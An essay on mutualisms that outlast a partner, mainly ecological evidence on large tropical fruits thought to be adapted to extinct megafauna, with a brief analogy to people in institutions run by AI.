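# Mutualisms that outlast a partner's usefulness, from the fruits of extinct giants to institutions run by AI

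## What a mutualism is and how it can outlive its purpose

A mutualism is a relation between two species in which each gets a net benefit from the other. Bees drink nectar and carry pollen between flowers. Certain ants feed on the sugary secretions of plants and other insects, and protect them from attackers. Bronstein and Sridhar (2024), in *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, describe such relations as trades in a "biological marketplace", where each side gives what it can produce in excess and receives what it could not get easily, or at all, by itself. Plants, for example, can make sugar from sunlight but can't move around, so they trade sugar for the help of animals, which can move but have to find their sugar.

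The definition requires that both partners gain on balance, but biologists have often measured the gain for only one. *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions* notes that many studies have shown that microbes benefit their animal hosts, while few have shown that the hosts benefit the microbes. Some relationships called mutualisms may therefore not meet the definition.

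### Fruit as payment

The forest tree *Balanites wilsoniana* drops fruits 10 to 15 centimetres long that weigh 100 to 150 grams. About 40 grams of that is a hard nut with the seed inside. The other 60 to 110 grams is flesh and skin, which is there to be eaten and does not nourish the seed. Elephants get food from the fruit and disperse the seed by swallowing the nut and dropping it intact somewhere else. *Neotropical Anachronisms* (Janzen and Martin, 1982) compares two parts of Uganda's Kibale Forest. Where elephants were numerous, they had cleared away all the fallen fruit, and seeds were germinating in their dung along the trails. Where elephants had disappeared, the fruit lay rotting under the trees. The comparison is informal, but it shows that elephants were removing the fruit and dispersing the seeds.

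A tree benefits from having its seeds moved mostly because seeds and seedlings do badly beneath their parent. Janzen and Martin describe the dangers there for *Scheelea rostrata*, a Central American palm. Beetles lay their eggs on nearly every exposed nut, and the larvae eat the seeds. Rodents gnaw open many of the rest. A seedling that escapes both grows up in the shade of an adult palm, one of the strongest competitors it could have. A seed disperser is an animal that carries seeds away from the parent plant and leaves them alive, and many fruit-eaters fail to do one or the other. Some chew off the pulp and spit the nut out where they stand. Ecologists call the worst of these animals fruit thieves.

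The sugary pulp takes a lot of energy to make, and *Exaptation Traits for Megafaunal Mutualisms as a Factor in Plant Domestication* treats its existence as a sign of how much a plant benefits when animals carry its seeds in their guts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tree could have put that sugar into growth and extra seeds and gained two more surviving seedlings, and that transport by elephants adds five. The tree gains three seedlings overall. Without elephants, it gains none of the five but still forgoes the two, so it does worse than a neighbour with less pulp.

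"Payment" is a figure of speech here. Natural selection takes the place of any agreement between the tree and the elephant.

### Selection, and what happens when it relaxes

A trait is any feature of an organism, such as the size of its fruit, the month it ripens or the thickness of a nut wall. Individuals of one species differ in their traits, and they inherit some of these differences from their parents. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because they help individuals leave more offspring. If slightly sweeter pulp helps trees leave more offspring than their neighbours, sweeter pulp will be a little more common in the next generation, and after many generations most trees may have it.

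Fitness is the measure of success in this process. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* defines it as the average lifetime contribution that individuals with a given set of genes make to the population after one or more generations. Strength and long life therefore count only so far as they lead to descendants. The paper gives the example of two lions. One rules his pride into old age but is sterile, so his fitness is zero. The other is weak but mates in secret and passes on his genes.

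It is safer to define fitness as the number of offspring that carriers of a trait can be expected to leave in a given environment than as the number an organism actually leaves. If fitness were the actual number, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, an old problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Lightning may kill one of two identical trees without making the other fitter. The environment matters for fruit because the same pulp can raise a tree's fitness in a forest with elephants and lower it in a forest without them.

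Evolution happens over generations, and their length varies widely between species. BirdLife International's *red list glossary* defines generation length as the average age of the parents in a population. The median for birds is about three years, according to *Generation lengths of the world's birds and their implications for extinction risk*, so a typical bird species goes through more than 3,300 generations in ten thousand years. The trees that interested Janzen and Martin live for 100 to 500 years. If the average parent among them were a century old, they would go through only 100 generations in the same time.

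Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of natural selection that used to maintain a trait. The usual example is eyes in a lightless cave, but others include a plant's defences on an island without plant-eaters and resistance to a poison that has gone from the environment. The trait does not necessarily fade as a result, as Lahti, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Relaxed selection in the wild*. They treat the selection on a trait as the sum of several sources, each with its own strength and direction. Biologists can usually predict which way a trait will change when a strong new source appears, but when an old one disappears, the outcome depends on all the others, which may be weak, opposed or unknown. A penguin's wings, for example, are no longer used for flight but are still under strong selection because penguins swim with them.

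The palm nut shows this within a single fruit. Janzen and Martin suspect that its thick wall evolved largely to withstand the molars of large extinct mammals. But rodents still gnaw at that wall and beetle larvae still drill into it, so the loss of the big animals removed only one of the reasons for a thick wall. The pulp is more likely to shrink, because its main use was to get the fruit eaten, and if no suitable animal comes it is hard to see what else would favour so much of it. How fast such a trait shrinks depends on how much it hinders the plant's survival and reproduction, and on how mutations accumulate.

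### The missing animals

Most very large mammals in the Americas died out at the end of the last ice age, roughly 10,000 years ago. Prates and Perez (2021), in *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, put the North American loss at 37 genera (groups of closely related species), or 70 percent of the mammals over 44 kilograms. For South America, they put it at 82 percent of species. Biologists call such animals megafauna, though some authors reserve the word for animals over 1,000 kilograms. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eaters in that heaviest class worldwide in the late ice age, of which 11 survived.

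"Ten thousand years ago" is a rough date for extinctions that took thousands of years. Svenning and colleagues date the start of the American extinctions to between 20,000 and 15,000 years ago, with some species surviving until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago. Two teeth from camel-like animals in Brazil are only about 3,500 years old, as Science News reported in *Giant camel-like creatures lived thousands of years longer than once thought*. So some plants may have lost their last large partners much more recently than 10,000 years ago.

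In a 1982 paper, the ecologist Daniel Janzen and the geoscientist Paul Martin proposed that a number of Central American trees still bear fruit for large animals that are now extinct. They imagined gomphotheres, relatives of the elephants, swallowing the fruit of one such tree, the *Scheelea* palm. As evidence for the general claim, they cited the size and structure of the fruits, the large amounts that rot uneaten, and the appetite of horses and cattle for them.

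Janzen and Martin called such a leftover an anachronism, a trait best explained by a partner or enemy that no longer exists. They included enemies because they suspected that long spines on certain trees are defences against extinct browsers. The term describes a trait's origin and leaves open whether the trait is still useful. *Seed Dispersal Anachronisms* (Guimarães, Galetti and Jordano, 2008) identifies 103 plant species of the American tropics with fruits of the sort that elephants eat in Africa, but stresses that many of these plants still have some dispersers, including rodents, tapirs, monkeys and even bats.

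### A partner that vanishes and a partner that stays

A mutualism can lose its point for the side that pays in two quite different ways.

In the first case, the partner disappears. The fruit ripens and falls, but no suitable animal comes to eat it. The Arnold Arboretum's *Anachronistic Fruits and the Ghosts Who Haunt Them* notes that the rotting pulp often kills the seeds. With no partner left to benefit from the pulp, the trait's fate depends only on selection and chance acting on the plant.

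In the second, the partner remains and takes what it is given but gives nothing back. Bronstein and Sridhar regard this as always possible in a cooperation where both sides must give something up, since one of them can do better by taking without giving. Beans and their relatives house soil bacteria in their roots, feed them carbon, and receive nitrogen in return. *From friend to foe and back* uses this pair as the example for its model, in which the bacteria always gain, while the plant gains or loses depending on how much nitrogen they supply.

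This second situation can also arise without cheating. A partner may keep delivering what it always has and become useless because the other side already has enough. Bronstein and Sridhar give the example of ants that guard plants. A limited number of ants can protect a plant completely. Any more add no protection but still have to be fed, so as their numbers grow, the plant eventually loses more by feeding the ants than it gains from them, even though the ants behave as they always have.

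In the invented example above, the tree uses two seedlings' worth of sugar and gets nothing in return, whether its partner is gone or is still present but no longer helps. But a partner that is still present lives partly on the sugar and loses something if the supply stops. Selection also keeps favouring individuals that are good at getting the sugar, so the partner may evolve to hold on to its share.

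*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) distinguishes three ways a mutualism can break down: it may turn into exploitation, one side may switch to new partners, or one side may give up the trade altogether. There is good evidence for the last two from one of the oldest mutualisms on land, in which plants feed fungi in their roots and get nutrients in return. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate occasions on which a line of seed plants ended this partnership completely. The break was stable only where the plants had partnered with other root microbes or evolved another way to get nutrients. That is a discouraging precedent for any partner that can be replaced, although a count of completed breaks cannot show how often plants with a substitute kept feeding the fungi.

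The big American fruits belong to the first situation, since the animals are gone, while the question about people and AI belongs to the second. If institutions run by AI came to need nothing that people can supply, people would still be there and would still depend on what those institutions provided. They need not have become idle or dishonest. Like the surplus ants, they could be offering the same work as before to a partner that no longer has a use for it. A tree that makes pulp for extinct animals is evidence that one partner can keep providing a benefit for a long time without getting anything back. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the recipient is still present and its share could go to something else.

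### Trait, benefit and relationship

In the case of fruit, at least three things could outlive their purpose: the trait, which is the fruit with its pulp; the benefit the trait gives the partner, which is a meal; and the relationship, which is the exchange of a meal for seed transport. While elephants and *Balanites* trees live together, all three occur together, and nobody has a reason to distinguish them.

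When a mutualism breaks down, the trait, the benefit and the relationship don't always end together. In the part of Kibale without elephants, the trait remained, perhaps as tons of fruit, but the benefit and the relationship had ended. With a fruit thief, which eats the fruit without dispersing the seeds, the trait and the benefit persist and only the exchange is missing. Janzen and Martin suggest that agoutis, large rodents of the Central American forest, seldom got at palm pulp while gomphotheres were clearing the ground, and now eat it regularly. In that case, the benefit has passed to an animal for which the fruit did not evolve.

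If Janzen and Martin are right, native horses ate the hard round fruits of jicaro trees (*Crescentia alata*) and spread the seeds until those horses died out with the rest of the megafauna. The trees went on producing the fruit. Some ten thousand years later the Spanish brought domestic horses, which break the shells with their teeth, eat the pulp and pass live seeds in their dung. The trait lasted throughout, but the benefit and the relationship lapsed until the new horses arrived. An observer could not have predicted from the trees in the interval that the relationship would resume, and the persistence of the fruit did not help the extinct horses.

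Each partner in a mutualism depends on the benefit it receives. The survival of a trait such as a fruit helps a partner only if that partner is still there to eat it, and the survival of the relationship helps only if it still provides a benefit. The fact that a structure has lasted, whether in a forest or a government office, therefore does not by itself show that it still serves anyone.

Two questions need separate answers: what keeps a service going after the provider no longer needs it, and how long the service then lasts.

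## Large tropical fruits and the extinct mammals thought to have eaten them

Large American fruits can help answer those questions only if they are left over from a lost partnership. Biologists have argued about that since 1982, largely because nobody can observe what extinct animals such as gomphotheres ate. They have to infer the missing animal from the fruit, so they risk circular reasoning when they use the same animal to explain the fruit.

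### Fruit that rots under the tree

As many as 5,000 fruits can pile up beneath a single *Scheelea* palm in a month. Agoutis, peccaries and other animals eat the first to fall but are soon full, and the pulp of most of the rest rots on the ground. Janzen and Martin suggested that the crop had been well matched to animals that are now extinct. Earlier biologists had blamed hunters for killing the animals that would have eaten the surplus, or had thought the crop was poorly matched to the animals that ate it. In Janzen and Martin's reconstruction of a dry season 12,000 years ago, an imaginary herd of five gomphotheres visits the palm groves daily and eats about 5,000 fruits a day, as many as one palm can drop in a month.

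One palm is weak evidence, so they looked for other plants like it. In the lowland deciduous forest of Guanacaste, in north-western Costa Rica, they counted at least 39 species of trees and large shrubs whose fruits seemed reasonable candidates for having been eaten by extinct large mammals. These fruits are large, have rich pulp and do not split open when ripe. They look, feel and taste like fruits that large mammals eat in Africa. Most have seeds with a tough coat or shell that can survive chewing, and soft seeds are either tiny, as in figs, or embedded in a hard core. The fruit drops to the ground when ripe or earlier, which suits an animal that cannot climb or fly. Different species ripen at different times of year.

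Much of the fruit today rots uneaten, even in national parks where wild animals may be as numerous as they were before Columbus. Peccaries, tapirs and agoutis are often the only dispersers left, but they kill many of the seeds they handle. Horses, pigs and cattle, which Europeans introduced, eagerly eat the fallen fruit and pass at least some of the seeds alive.

The trees also tend to grow where a heavy animal could walk. In southern Sonora, Mexico, Janzen and Martin found no fruits or seeds suited to transport by large mammals among the 32 prominent woody species a botanist had listed on steep, rocky slopes. They named eight species with such fruits on the adjacent floodplains and canyon bottoms. This suggests that large mammals dispersed the trees, but valley floors also have deeper soil and more water than the slopes, and either might favour trees whose fruit takes a lot of resources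 to grow.

The most important comparison for Janzen's argument came from Africa. *Balanites* fruit rotted in the part of Kibale Forest without elephants. Janzen had also watched fallen fruit elsewhere in Uganda and in Cameroon, and had rarely seen any left over where the full set of animals survived. If he was right, heaps of rotting fruit are a sign that a forest has lost animals that used to eat it.

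Janzen and Martin also proposed a broader test. If big mammals shaped such fruits, the fruits should be common in tropical America, Africa and Asia, and scarce in New Guinea and tropical Australia, which never had a comparable set of large mammals. The test is a good idea, but New Guinea and Australia are imperfect controls because they have cassowaries, heavy flightless birds that Guimarães and colleagues count among the large living seed dispersers. Some biologists have proposed that animal-dispersed fruits are bigger in the Old World tropics than in tropical America because the fruit-eaters there are bigger. Guimarães and colleagues object that this overlooks South America's extinct giants, which were at least as diverse. But if those giants shaped American fruits, and the fruits have hardly changed since, American fruits should be about as large as African ones, so a real difference in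 size would be a problem for the hypothesis.

### The jicaro tree and its horses

The jicaro is the best-documented case in the 1982 paper. It is a spreading tree, 3 to 4 metres high, that would fit in on an African savanna. Its round, hard fruits are 6 to 15 centimetres across and hold 200 to 800 seeds. They fall while still green, and after a month or more on the ground the pulp turns into a black slime that smells foul and tastes sweet. The shell does not open by itself, and where there are no horses, the pulp ferments in the rainy season and kills the seeds. A fruit occasionally cracks when it lands, but Janzen never found a seedling from one. Squirrels gnaw into a few fruits and eat the seeds, dropping some on the way.

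A horse must apply about 200 kilograms of pressure to break the fruit's shell. In Santa Rosa National Park, in Guanacaste, a herd of 17 free-ranging horses ate 666 fruits in 24 hours, or about 39 each. At 200 to 800 seeds per fruit, the fruits each horse opened held roughly 8,000 to 31,000 seeds. Hunger does not seem to have been the reason, because three well-fed captive horses ate 10 to 15 fruits at each of two daily meals for more than ten days. About 97 percent of the filled seeds that Janzen and Martin washed out of dung germinated on moist soil or paper.

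The 97 percent germination rate covers only seeds that had come through the horse in good condition, and nobody knew how many others the horse had crushed or digested. Seeds washed straight out of the pulp germinated at the same rate, so passing through the horse's gut does not help a jicaro seed sprout. The horse helps by freeing the seed from a shell in which it would have died and dropping it somewhere else.

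The observations of young trees matter more than the germination figures. Saplings were common where horses grazed, both inside and outside the park, unless the ground burned every year. In the parts of the park that horses could not reach, seedlings and saplings were extremely rare, even in dense stands of adult trees that seldom burned. So the horses were probably helping the trees reproduce, not just eating their fruit.

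The comparison is still between places that may have differed in other ways. Horses eat grass as well as fruit, and a sapling may do better where the grass around it is short. An experimenter could separate the effects of seed dispersal and grazing by fencing horses out of some plots and planting jicaro seeds there by hand. Janzen and Martin saw that horses made such local experiments possible, but the paper does not include one.

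Even a perfect experiment would show only that horses can disperse jicaro seeds today. Horse fossils are common in the Costa Rican lowlands, so a similar animal once lived there, and it is reasonable to think that it ate jicaro. But the experiment would not show whether horses shaped the fruit's evolution or found a fruit that already suited them. Janzen and Martin wrote cautiously that there "might even be" some coevolution between the two, meaning that each partner's traits changed in response to the other's.

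### Wasteful trees and a loose definition

Perhaps the trees are inefficient. The ecologist Henry Howe had suggested this in 1980 about a tree in Panama's rainforest, in *Monkey Dispersal and Waste of a Neotropical Fruit*. The idea is plausible because, in a stable population, a tree that lives for two centuries leaves on average only one offspring that survives to replace it. It can do that even if it loses nearly all its fruit every year, so a pile of rotting fruit does not by itself show that a partner has vanished.

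Janzen and Martin replied that African trees that still have all their animals do not seem to waste fruit on this scale. That is the right kind of reply, but it relied on what Janzen had seen on his travels, not on fruit counts from a set of forests. They also argued that even if living animals ate the whole crop in truly untouched American forests, someone would still have to explain what had become of the seeds that extinct mammals used to carry. This second argument weakens their case. It assumes that extinct mammals carried the seeds, and it would let the hypothesis stand without the rotting fruit that had prompted it, which would make the hypothesis hard to refute.

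Howe returned to the subject in 1985 with *Gomphothere Fruits: A Critique*. He wrote that the ecological and evolutionary assumptions behind the idea "need rethinking", and he hoped for "an edifying refinement". Guimarães and colleagues, who quote him, attribute the long dispute to a lack of precise definitions and specific predictions. They also concede to the critics that living animals or running water disperse many of the species on the 1982 list. The list includes figs, for instance, which bats and birds eat in quantity. Janzen and Martin had said that fig trees produce more fruit than those animals can eat, but one could say the same of many trees.

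A more serious problem was that the loose definition made the argument circular. Rotting under the tree and appealing to horses and cattle helped qualify a species for the list, and the same traits were the evidence that the listed species had lost a large partner. A plant that living animals dispersed well and cattle ignored would not have been listed, so it could never have counted against the idea.

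For years the hypothesis was popular but little tested. In the blog post *O Best Beloved Just So Stories in Ecology and Evolution* (2014), an ecologist listed the idea that some fruits evolved to be eaten by mammoths among their favourite "just-so stories", appealing but possibly untrue accounts of how a trait arose. Doughty (2016) still described a "strong debate" over how far large-seeded American trees had coevolved with extinct fruit-eaters.

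### A definition borrowed from elephants

In 2008, Guimarães and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by basing their definition on the fruits that elephants eat in Africa, which an earlier study had sorted into two types. The first is a fleshy fruit 4 to 10 centimetres in diameter with no more than five large seeds, generally over 2 centimetres across. The second is a fleshy fruit over 10 centimetres in diameter with more than 100 small seeds. The researchers counted any American plant whose fruit matched either description as megafaunal, regardless of whether the fruit rots in Brazil or Brazilian cattle like it. By "megafaunal" they meant suited to animals over 1,000 kilograms.

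Of the 1,361 species in their data, 103 qualified, or about one in thirteen. They came from many unrelated families, though nearly half were legumes or palms. Because related plants tend to have similar fruits, the researchers compared megafaunal species with other members of the same family. In all 13 families with enough data, the megafaunal species had longer and wider fruits on average. Their fruits were also heavier in all 10 families with enough data on fruit weight, and their seeds were heavier in all 9 with enough data on seed weight. They had more seeds per fruit in 11 of 13 families. If size were unrelated to the grouping, a difference in the same direction in all 13 families would occur about once in 8,000 tries.

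The researchers selected the megafaunal species by fruit diameter, so these species were almost certain to have wider fruits than their relatives. The result for seed weight is also partly built in, since fruits of the first type qualify only if their seeds are large. The comparison does show that the pattern recurs across many families rather than in just one lineage, but it cannot show that large animals caused it.

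Colour is more informative because it was not used to define megafaunal fruits. About 94 percent of them were some shade of brown, green or yellow, whereas black, purple and red were the main colours in the plant communities used for comparison. Bright red and black fruits generally attract birds, while dull colours suggest that mammals ate the fruit, though not necessarily very large mammals.

Palms of the genus *Attalea* do not fit easily with the original account. The species that met the megafaunal definition had fruits no larger than those of several relatives that rodents disperse. One of the rodent-dispersed palms was *Attalea butyracea*, which some botanists consider the same species as *Scheelea rostrata*, the palm Janzen and Martin began with.

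The new definition removes the circularity from the choice of species, because a researcher who knew nothing about gomphotheres could measure the fruits and get the same list. Linking the listed species to extinct animals still requires an inference by analogy. Elephants eat fruits of this shape in Africa, so similar animals are inferred to have shaped the fruits in Brazil. This assumes that elephants are the reason African fruits have this shape and that nothing else could have produced it in Brazil. Guimarães and colleagues name another possible cause, which is that large seeds help seedlings establish on poor soils and on land that floods or dries out for part of the year. Megafaunal fruits made up 30 percent of the species at their site in the Pantanal, a Brazilian wetland, but only 13 percent of the fleshy-fruited trees at a site in the Atlantic rainforest. Either large mammals or flooding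 might explain that difference.

### Offering the fruit to living animals

If large extinct mammals shaped these fruits, similar living animals should swallow the fruit and pass the seeds unharmed. A few researchers have tested this, with mixed results.

Janzen and Martin had extended their idea to several North American trees, including the persimmon, the pawpaw and the Osage orange, whose bumpy green fruit is about the size of a grapefruit. Boone, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Potential Pleistocene Mammal Seed Dispersal in Anachronistic Fruits*, offered all three fruits to elephants and horses. Neither animal would eat pawpaw. No persimmon or Osage orange seeds survived a horse's gut. The researchers concluded that extinct relatives of elephants could have been important dispersers of persimmon but probably not of the other two, and that horses would have been poor dispersers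 of all three. The lack of support for the Osage orange is notable because it is one of the most popular examples of Janzen and Martin's idea.

The keule (*Gomortega keule*), an endangered Chilean tree, is an even better warning because its fruit fits the definition of an elephant fruit with few seeds so well. Muñoz-Concha, Muñoz and Loayza (2020), in *Anachronic Fruit Traits and Natural History*, measured 2,538 of the fruits. They are large, fleshy and yellow, fall when ripe, and usually contain one big seed in a woody stone. No native mammal over 50 kilograms lives near the trees today. The researchers fed the fruit to zoo and farm animals, then collected the stones and planted them. Most animals ate the flesh and spat out the stone. Only the hippopotamus supplied stones that had passed through the gut.

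| What happened to the stone | Seeds that germinated (average) |
|---|---|
| Left intact | 72% |
| Pigs discarded it | 70% |
| Horses discarded it | 64% |
| Researchers cracked it | 60% |
| Cattle discarded it | 45% |
| Elephants discarded it | 37% |
| It passed through a hippopotamus | 15% |

Keule stones germinated significantly less often after handling by elephants, cattle or the hippopotamus than when left untouched, probably because a heavy bite damages the seed inside. Muñoz-Concha and colleagues therefore suspect that gomphotheres dispersed keule inefficiently, though they may have compensated by eating a lot of the fruit. The researchers consider extinct horses and ground sloths more likely partners. They also acknowledge that keule may owe its large fruit partly to its ancestry, because most species in its order have large fruits that animals disperse.

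The trial was small and used zoo elephants, which may differ from gomphotheres as seed dispersers. A tree can also benefit from an elephant even if fewer of its seeds germinate, for example if a third of the seeds the elephant carries will sprout and hardly any survive under the parent. The trial shows only that a fruit can fit the definition without any guarantee that the obvious large animal would have been a good partner.

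### Fruit in the teeth of a gomphothere

Until recently, the argument lacked direct evidence that the extinct animals ate such fruit. In *Fossil evidence of proboscidean frugivory and its lasting impact on South American ecosystems*, González-Guarda, Loayza and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the teeth of *Notiomastodon platensis*, a South American gomphothere that news reports generally call a mastodon. They examined 96 fossil teeth from sites spread over 1,500 kilometres of Chile, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The disappearance of mastodons still threatens the native forests of South America* (2025). Nearly half came from one ancient lake bed, Tagua Tagua.

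The team studied the teeth in three ways. The chemistry of tooth enamel reflects the vegetation an animal fed on, and it indicated wooded country. Microscopic scratches and pits on the chewing surface reflect the texture of an animal's last meals. Hardened plaque traps bits of food, and in it the team found starch grains and plant tissue typical of fleshy fruits such as those of the Chilean palm (*Jubaea chilensis*). Plaque is the most direct evidence of the three because it contains remains of the food itself.

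The teeth show that one large extinct mammal ate fleshy fruit, which many biologists had assumed but nobody had demonstrated so directly. They do not prove that megafauna shaped today's forests, although Rivals (2025), one of the researchers, calls the result "long-awaited proof" of this in *When lost giants were the architects of Neotropical forests*. They also do not show how much of the animal's diet was fruit. Rivals calls it a regular fruit-eater, while Luntz (2025), in *South American Forests Are Still Missing Their Mastodons 10,000 Years Later*, prefers "occasional". Starch in plaque cannot show whether the seeds came out alive. Nautilus' *How Ancient Beasts Spread Sweet Fruits* (2025) includes keule, whose seeds did badly after elephants chewed them, among the fruits the animal may have eaten. The evidence also comes from Chile, far from the Costa Rican lowlands where the hypothesis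 began.

In the second half of the study, which covers living plants, González-Guarda and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to relate the loss of large seed dispersers to the extinction risk of plants with megafaunal fruits in different parts of South America. The risk was higher in regions without smaller animals that could disperse the seeds instead. Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona reports that 40 percent of these species are threatened in central Chile, four times the rate in tropical regions where tapirs or monkeys still move the seeds.

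The fourfold difference is large and in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but central Chile differs from the Amazon in more than its lack of tapirs. Muñoz-Concha and colleagues note that plantations of non-native trees have replaced much of the forest where keule grew, and the species now survives in 25 populations. Clearing on that scale would endanger a tree with any kind of fruit. The list of affected species is also somewhat too broad. The university names the monkey puzzle as one of the "living remnants of an extinct interaction", but it is a conifer, with large seeds in cones and no fleshy fruit.

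The model deals with the survival of whole species and does not measure whether any plant's fruit has shrunk or kept its size since the gomphotheres died out. But it suggests that the large fruits still around are a biased sample. Janzen and Martin pointed out that nobody can directly study the plants that went extinct along with their animals. If losing a partner raises the risk of extinction, leftover fruits may look so durable partly because the least durable plants are missing.

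### Seed sizes across Madagascar

Madagascar lost its giant animals much later than the Americas did. Every animal there over 10 kilograms died out about 1,000 years ago, including elephant birds, giant tortoises and lemurs far larger than any alive today. In *Legacy of the Lost and Pressure of the Present*, Pu, Zizka and Onstein (2025) asked whether seeds are still largest where the largest of these animals lived.

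They divided the island into squares of 30 by 30 kilometres and kept the 361 with enough data. For each square, they listed which of 2,852 plant species with seeds that animals swallow grow there, and which of 48 living and 15 extinct fruit-eaters live or lived there. They then took a figure near the top of the range for seed width and for the body weight of each group of animals. The statistical model also allowed for climate, altitude and human pressure, each of which might affect both plants and animals.

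The widest seed that any living fruit-eater on the island is known to disperse measures 24.6 millimetres. Fifteen plant species have wider seeds, up to 67.5 millimetres in the palm *Borassus madagascariensis*, and Pu and colleagues treat these as the anachronisms. In the 66 squares that contain at least one of these species, seeds were wider where the extinct animals had been heavier, and the weight of the living animals made no significant difference. In the other 295 squares, seeds were wider where the living animals were heavier, and the weight of the extinct animals made no significant difference.

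One would expect this pattern if extinct animals had influenced the vegetation, and it is hard to think of another hypothesis that would have predicted both halves of it. But the pattern is not strong. The model accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in seed width in the first group and 12 percent in the second. The researchers had measured seed widths for only 42 percent of the species and estimated the rest from related traits. This matters little, since they had measurements for all fifteen anachronisms and got very similar results without the estimates. The maps of the extinct animals are a bigger concern, because they are reconstructed from a patchy fossil record, and fossils survive better in some places than in others. When the researchers enlarged the squares to 45 kilometres, the model for squares with anachronistic plants no longer fitted well.

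The study's design gives two further reasons for caution. The researchers sorted the squares partly by seed size and then tried to explain seed size within each group, which can distort the relationships they were looking for. They also used the 95th percentile as their figure for the widest seeds, meaning the width that only 5 percent of the species in a square exceed. In a square with 100 plant species, the five with the widest seeds could have even wider ones without changing this figure much. One or two palms with very wide seeds may therefore have little effect on the number the model explains, in which case the result would be about large-seeded plants in general.

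The study concerns the mix of species in a place and does not track change within any one species. This limit matters most for its other main finding, that seeds tend to be smaller where human pressure is greater, mainly because the larger living fruit-eaters are missing there. Large-seeded species could have disappeared from those squares, or they could have stayed and evolved smaller seeds. Pu and colleagues say they cannot distinguish the two with their model, although they cite a Brazilian palm as evidence that seeds can shrink within decades. The same limit applies to the fifteen anachronisms. A palm with huge seeds still grows where elephant birds once lived, but its location does not show whether its seeds were once even larger.

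### The dodo and the tambalacoque

The best-known lost partnership, between the dodo and the tambalacoque tree, probably never existed in the form that made it famous. The tambalacoque (*Sideroxylon grandiflorum*) grows only on Mauritius, where the dodo lived until it died out in the seventeenth century. In 1977 the American ornithologist Stanley Temple reported in *Science* that only 13 tambalacoques were left, all of them dying and all, by his estimate, more than 300 years old. He inferred that no seed had sprouted since the dodo disappeared. He proposed that the seed's very thick stone had evolved to withstand the dodo's gizzard, the muscular stomach in which birds grind their food, and that a seed could break out only after a dodo had worn the stone down.

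Temple used turkeys in place of the extinct dodo and force-fed them 17 tambalacoque stones. The turkeys crushed seven and regurgitated or passed the other ten, and three of those ten germinated when he planted them. He suggested that they might be the first tambalacoque seeds to sprout in over 300 years.

Temple's story spread quickly, but his experiment had no control group, because he planted only stones that had been through a turkey. Botanists had reported in the 1940s that such seeds could germinate without any wear. In 1979 A. W. Owadally, of the Mauritian forestry service, replied in *Science* that foresters had been raising seedlings without the help of birds, and that a survey published in 1941 had recorded trees far too young to have lived alongside dodos. The estimated age of 300 years was a guess, because the tree has no annual rings to count. Later specialists put the population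 at several hundred. In 1991, in the journal *Oikos*, Mark Witmer and Anthony Cheke rejected the claim that the tree had depended on the dodo. Introduced pigs and monkeys that eat the fruit, together with competition from foreign plants, are a more ordinary explanation for its decline.

Temple's inference rested on much the same kinds of evidence as the one about American fruits: an oddly built fruit, a tree that seemed to be failing and a large extinct animal of about the right size. This evidence was not enough, and his claim that the tree could not reproduce without the dodo failed. Dodos may well have eaten tambalacoque fruit and carried some of the seeds, as giant tortoises may have done, and the critics' case did not depend on denying this.

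The jicaro case is stronger, partly because Janzen and Martin did plant seeds that had not passed through a horse. Those seeds grew just as well, which ruled out for jicaro the kind of dependence Temple had claimed for the tambalacoque. They could then make the more modest claim that the tree spreads much better with horses than without them, which the saplings in the horse pastures supported. There is less evidence that horses or other large mammals gave the fruit its present form. Selection by large mammals is the most likely explanation for many of the largest fruits, but it is a weak explanation for any particular species that nobody has examined beyond measuring its fruit.

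## How the plants survived without their main seed carriers

Guimarães and colleagues estimate that some tropical trees have gone 100 to 200 generations since the largest South American mammals died out. Over that many generations, even a small shortfall in replacement compounds. If a species starts with a million trees and each generation is 10 percent smaller than the last, about 27 trees remain after 100 generations. If each generation is 1 percent smaller, about 366,000 remain. So a species that is still common must have kept replacing itself almost fully after its old partners were gone.

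The plants got much of their help from substitute partners, species that take over part of a lost partner's role. The rest came from water and the trees' own ability to regrow.

### Rodents that steal from one another

Agoutis eat seeds, but they also bury some, one or two to a hole, to eat when fruit is scarce. A seed that no agouti digs up again is well placed to grow. Ecologists used to doubt that this helped trees much, because agoutis empty most of their holes and at first carry a seed only a few metres.

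In *Thieving rodents as substitute dispersers of megafaunal seeds*, Jansen, Hirsch and colleagues (2012) followed the seeds for longer. They studied a palm on Barro Colorado, an island in Panama. According to Scientific American's *Cache Crop*, they tied radio transmitters to 589 seeds, marked 16 agoutis to tell them apart, and filmed the places where the animals buried seeds. The agoutis repeatedly dug up each other's seeds and buried them somewhere else. Agoutis buried one seed 36 times and moved it at least 749 metres in total. An agouti ate it on the 209th day, 280 metres from where it had started.

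*Thieving rodents as saviours of tropical trees* (Max Planck Society, 2012) reports that about 35 percent of the seeds ended up more than 100 metres from where they started. Some 14 percent were still alive when the next year's fruit ripened and the agoutis lost interest in the old seeds. Yet the agoutis had emptied 99 percent of the holes by then, according to *Sowing forests* (Mittelman, Dracxler and colleagues, 2021), a review of 153 studies of agoutis and plants. Both figures can be true because agoutis often move the seeds they dig up instead of eating them, so someone who checked only the first hole would have counted nearly every seed as lost.

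Seeds benefit from burial as well as transport. In an earlier experiment that Mittelman and colleagues describe, 29.6 percent of the buried seeds of one palm germinated, compared with 2.6 percent of those left on the surface.

The Panama study ended well before the seeds could become adult trees, and Joshua Plotkin, a biologist who did not take part, told Scientific American that researchers still had to connect seed movement to the success of grown palms. The island may also be unusual, because its agouti population is very dense and seed theft depends on having neighbours. Silvius and Fragoso (2003), in *Red-rumped Agouti (Dasyprocta leporina) Home Range Use in an Amazonian Forest*, found that agoutis there kept to areas of 3 to 8.5 hectares and buried seeds close to the fruiting trees. A circular area of 8.5 hectares is only about 330 metres across, and a seed would rarely leave it unless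 a neighbouring agouti stole it.

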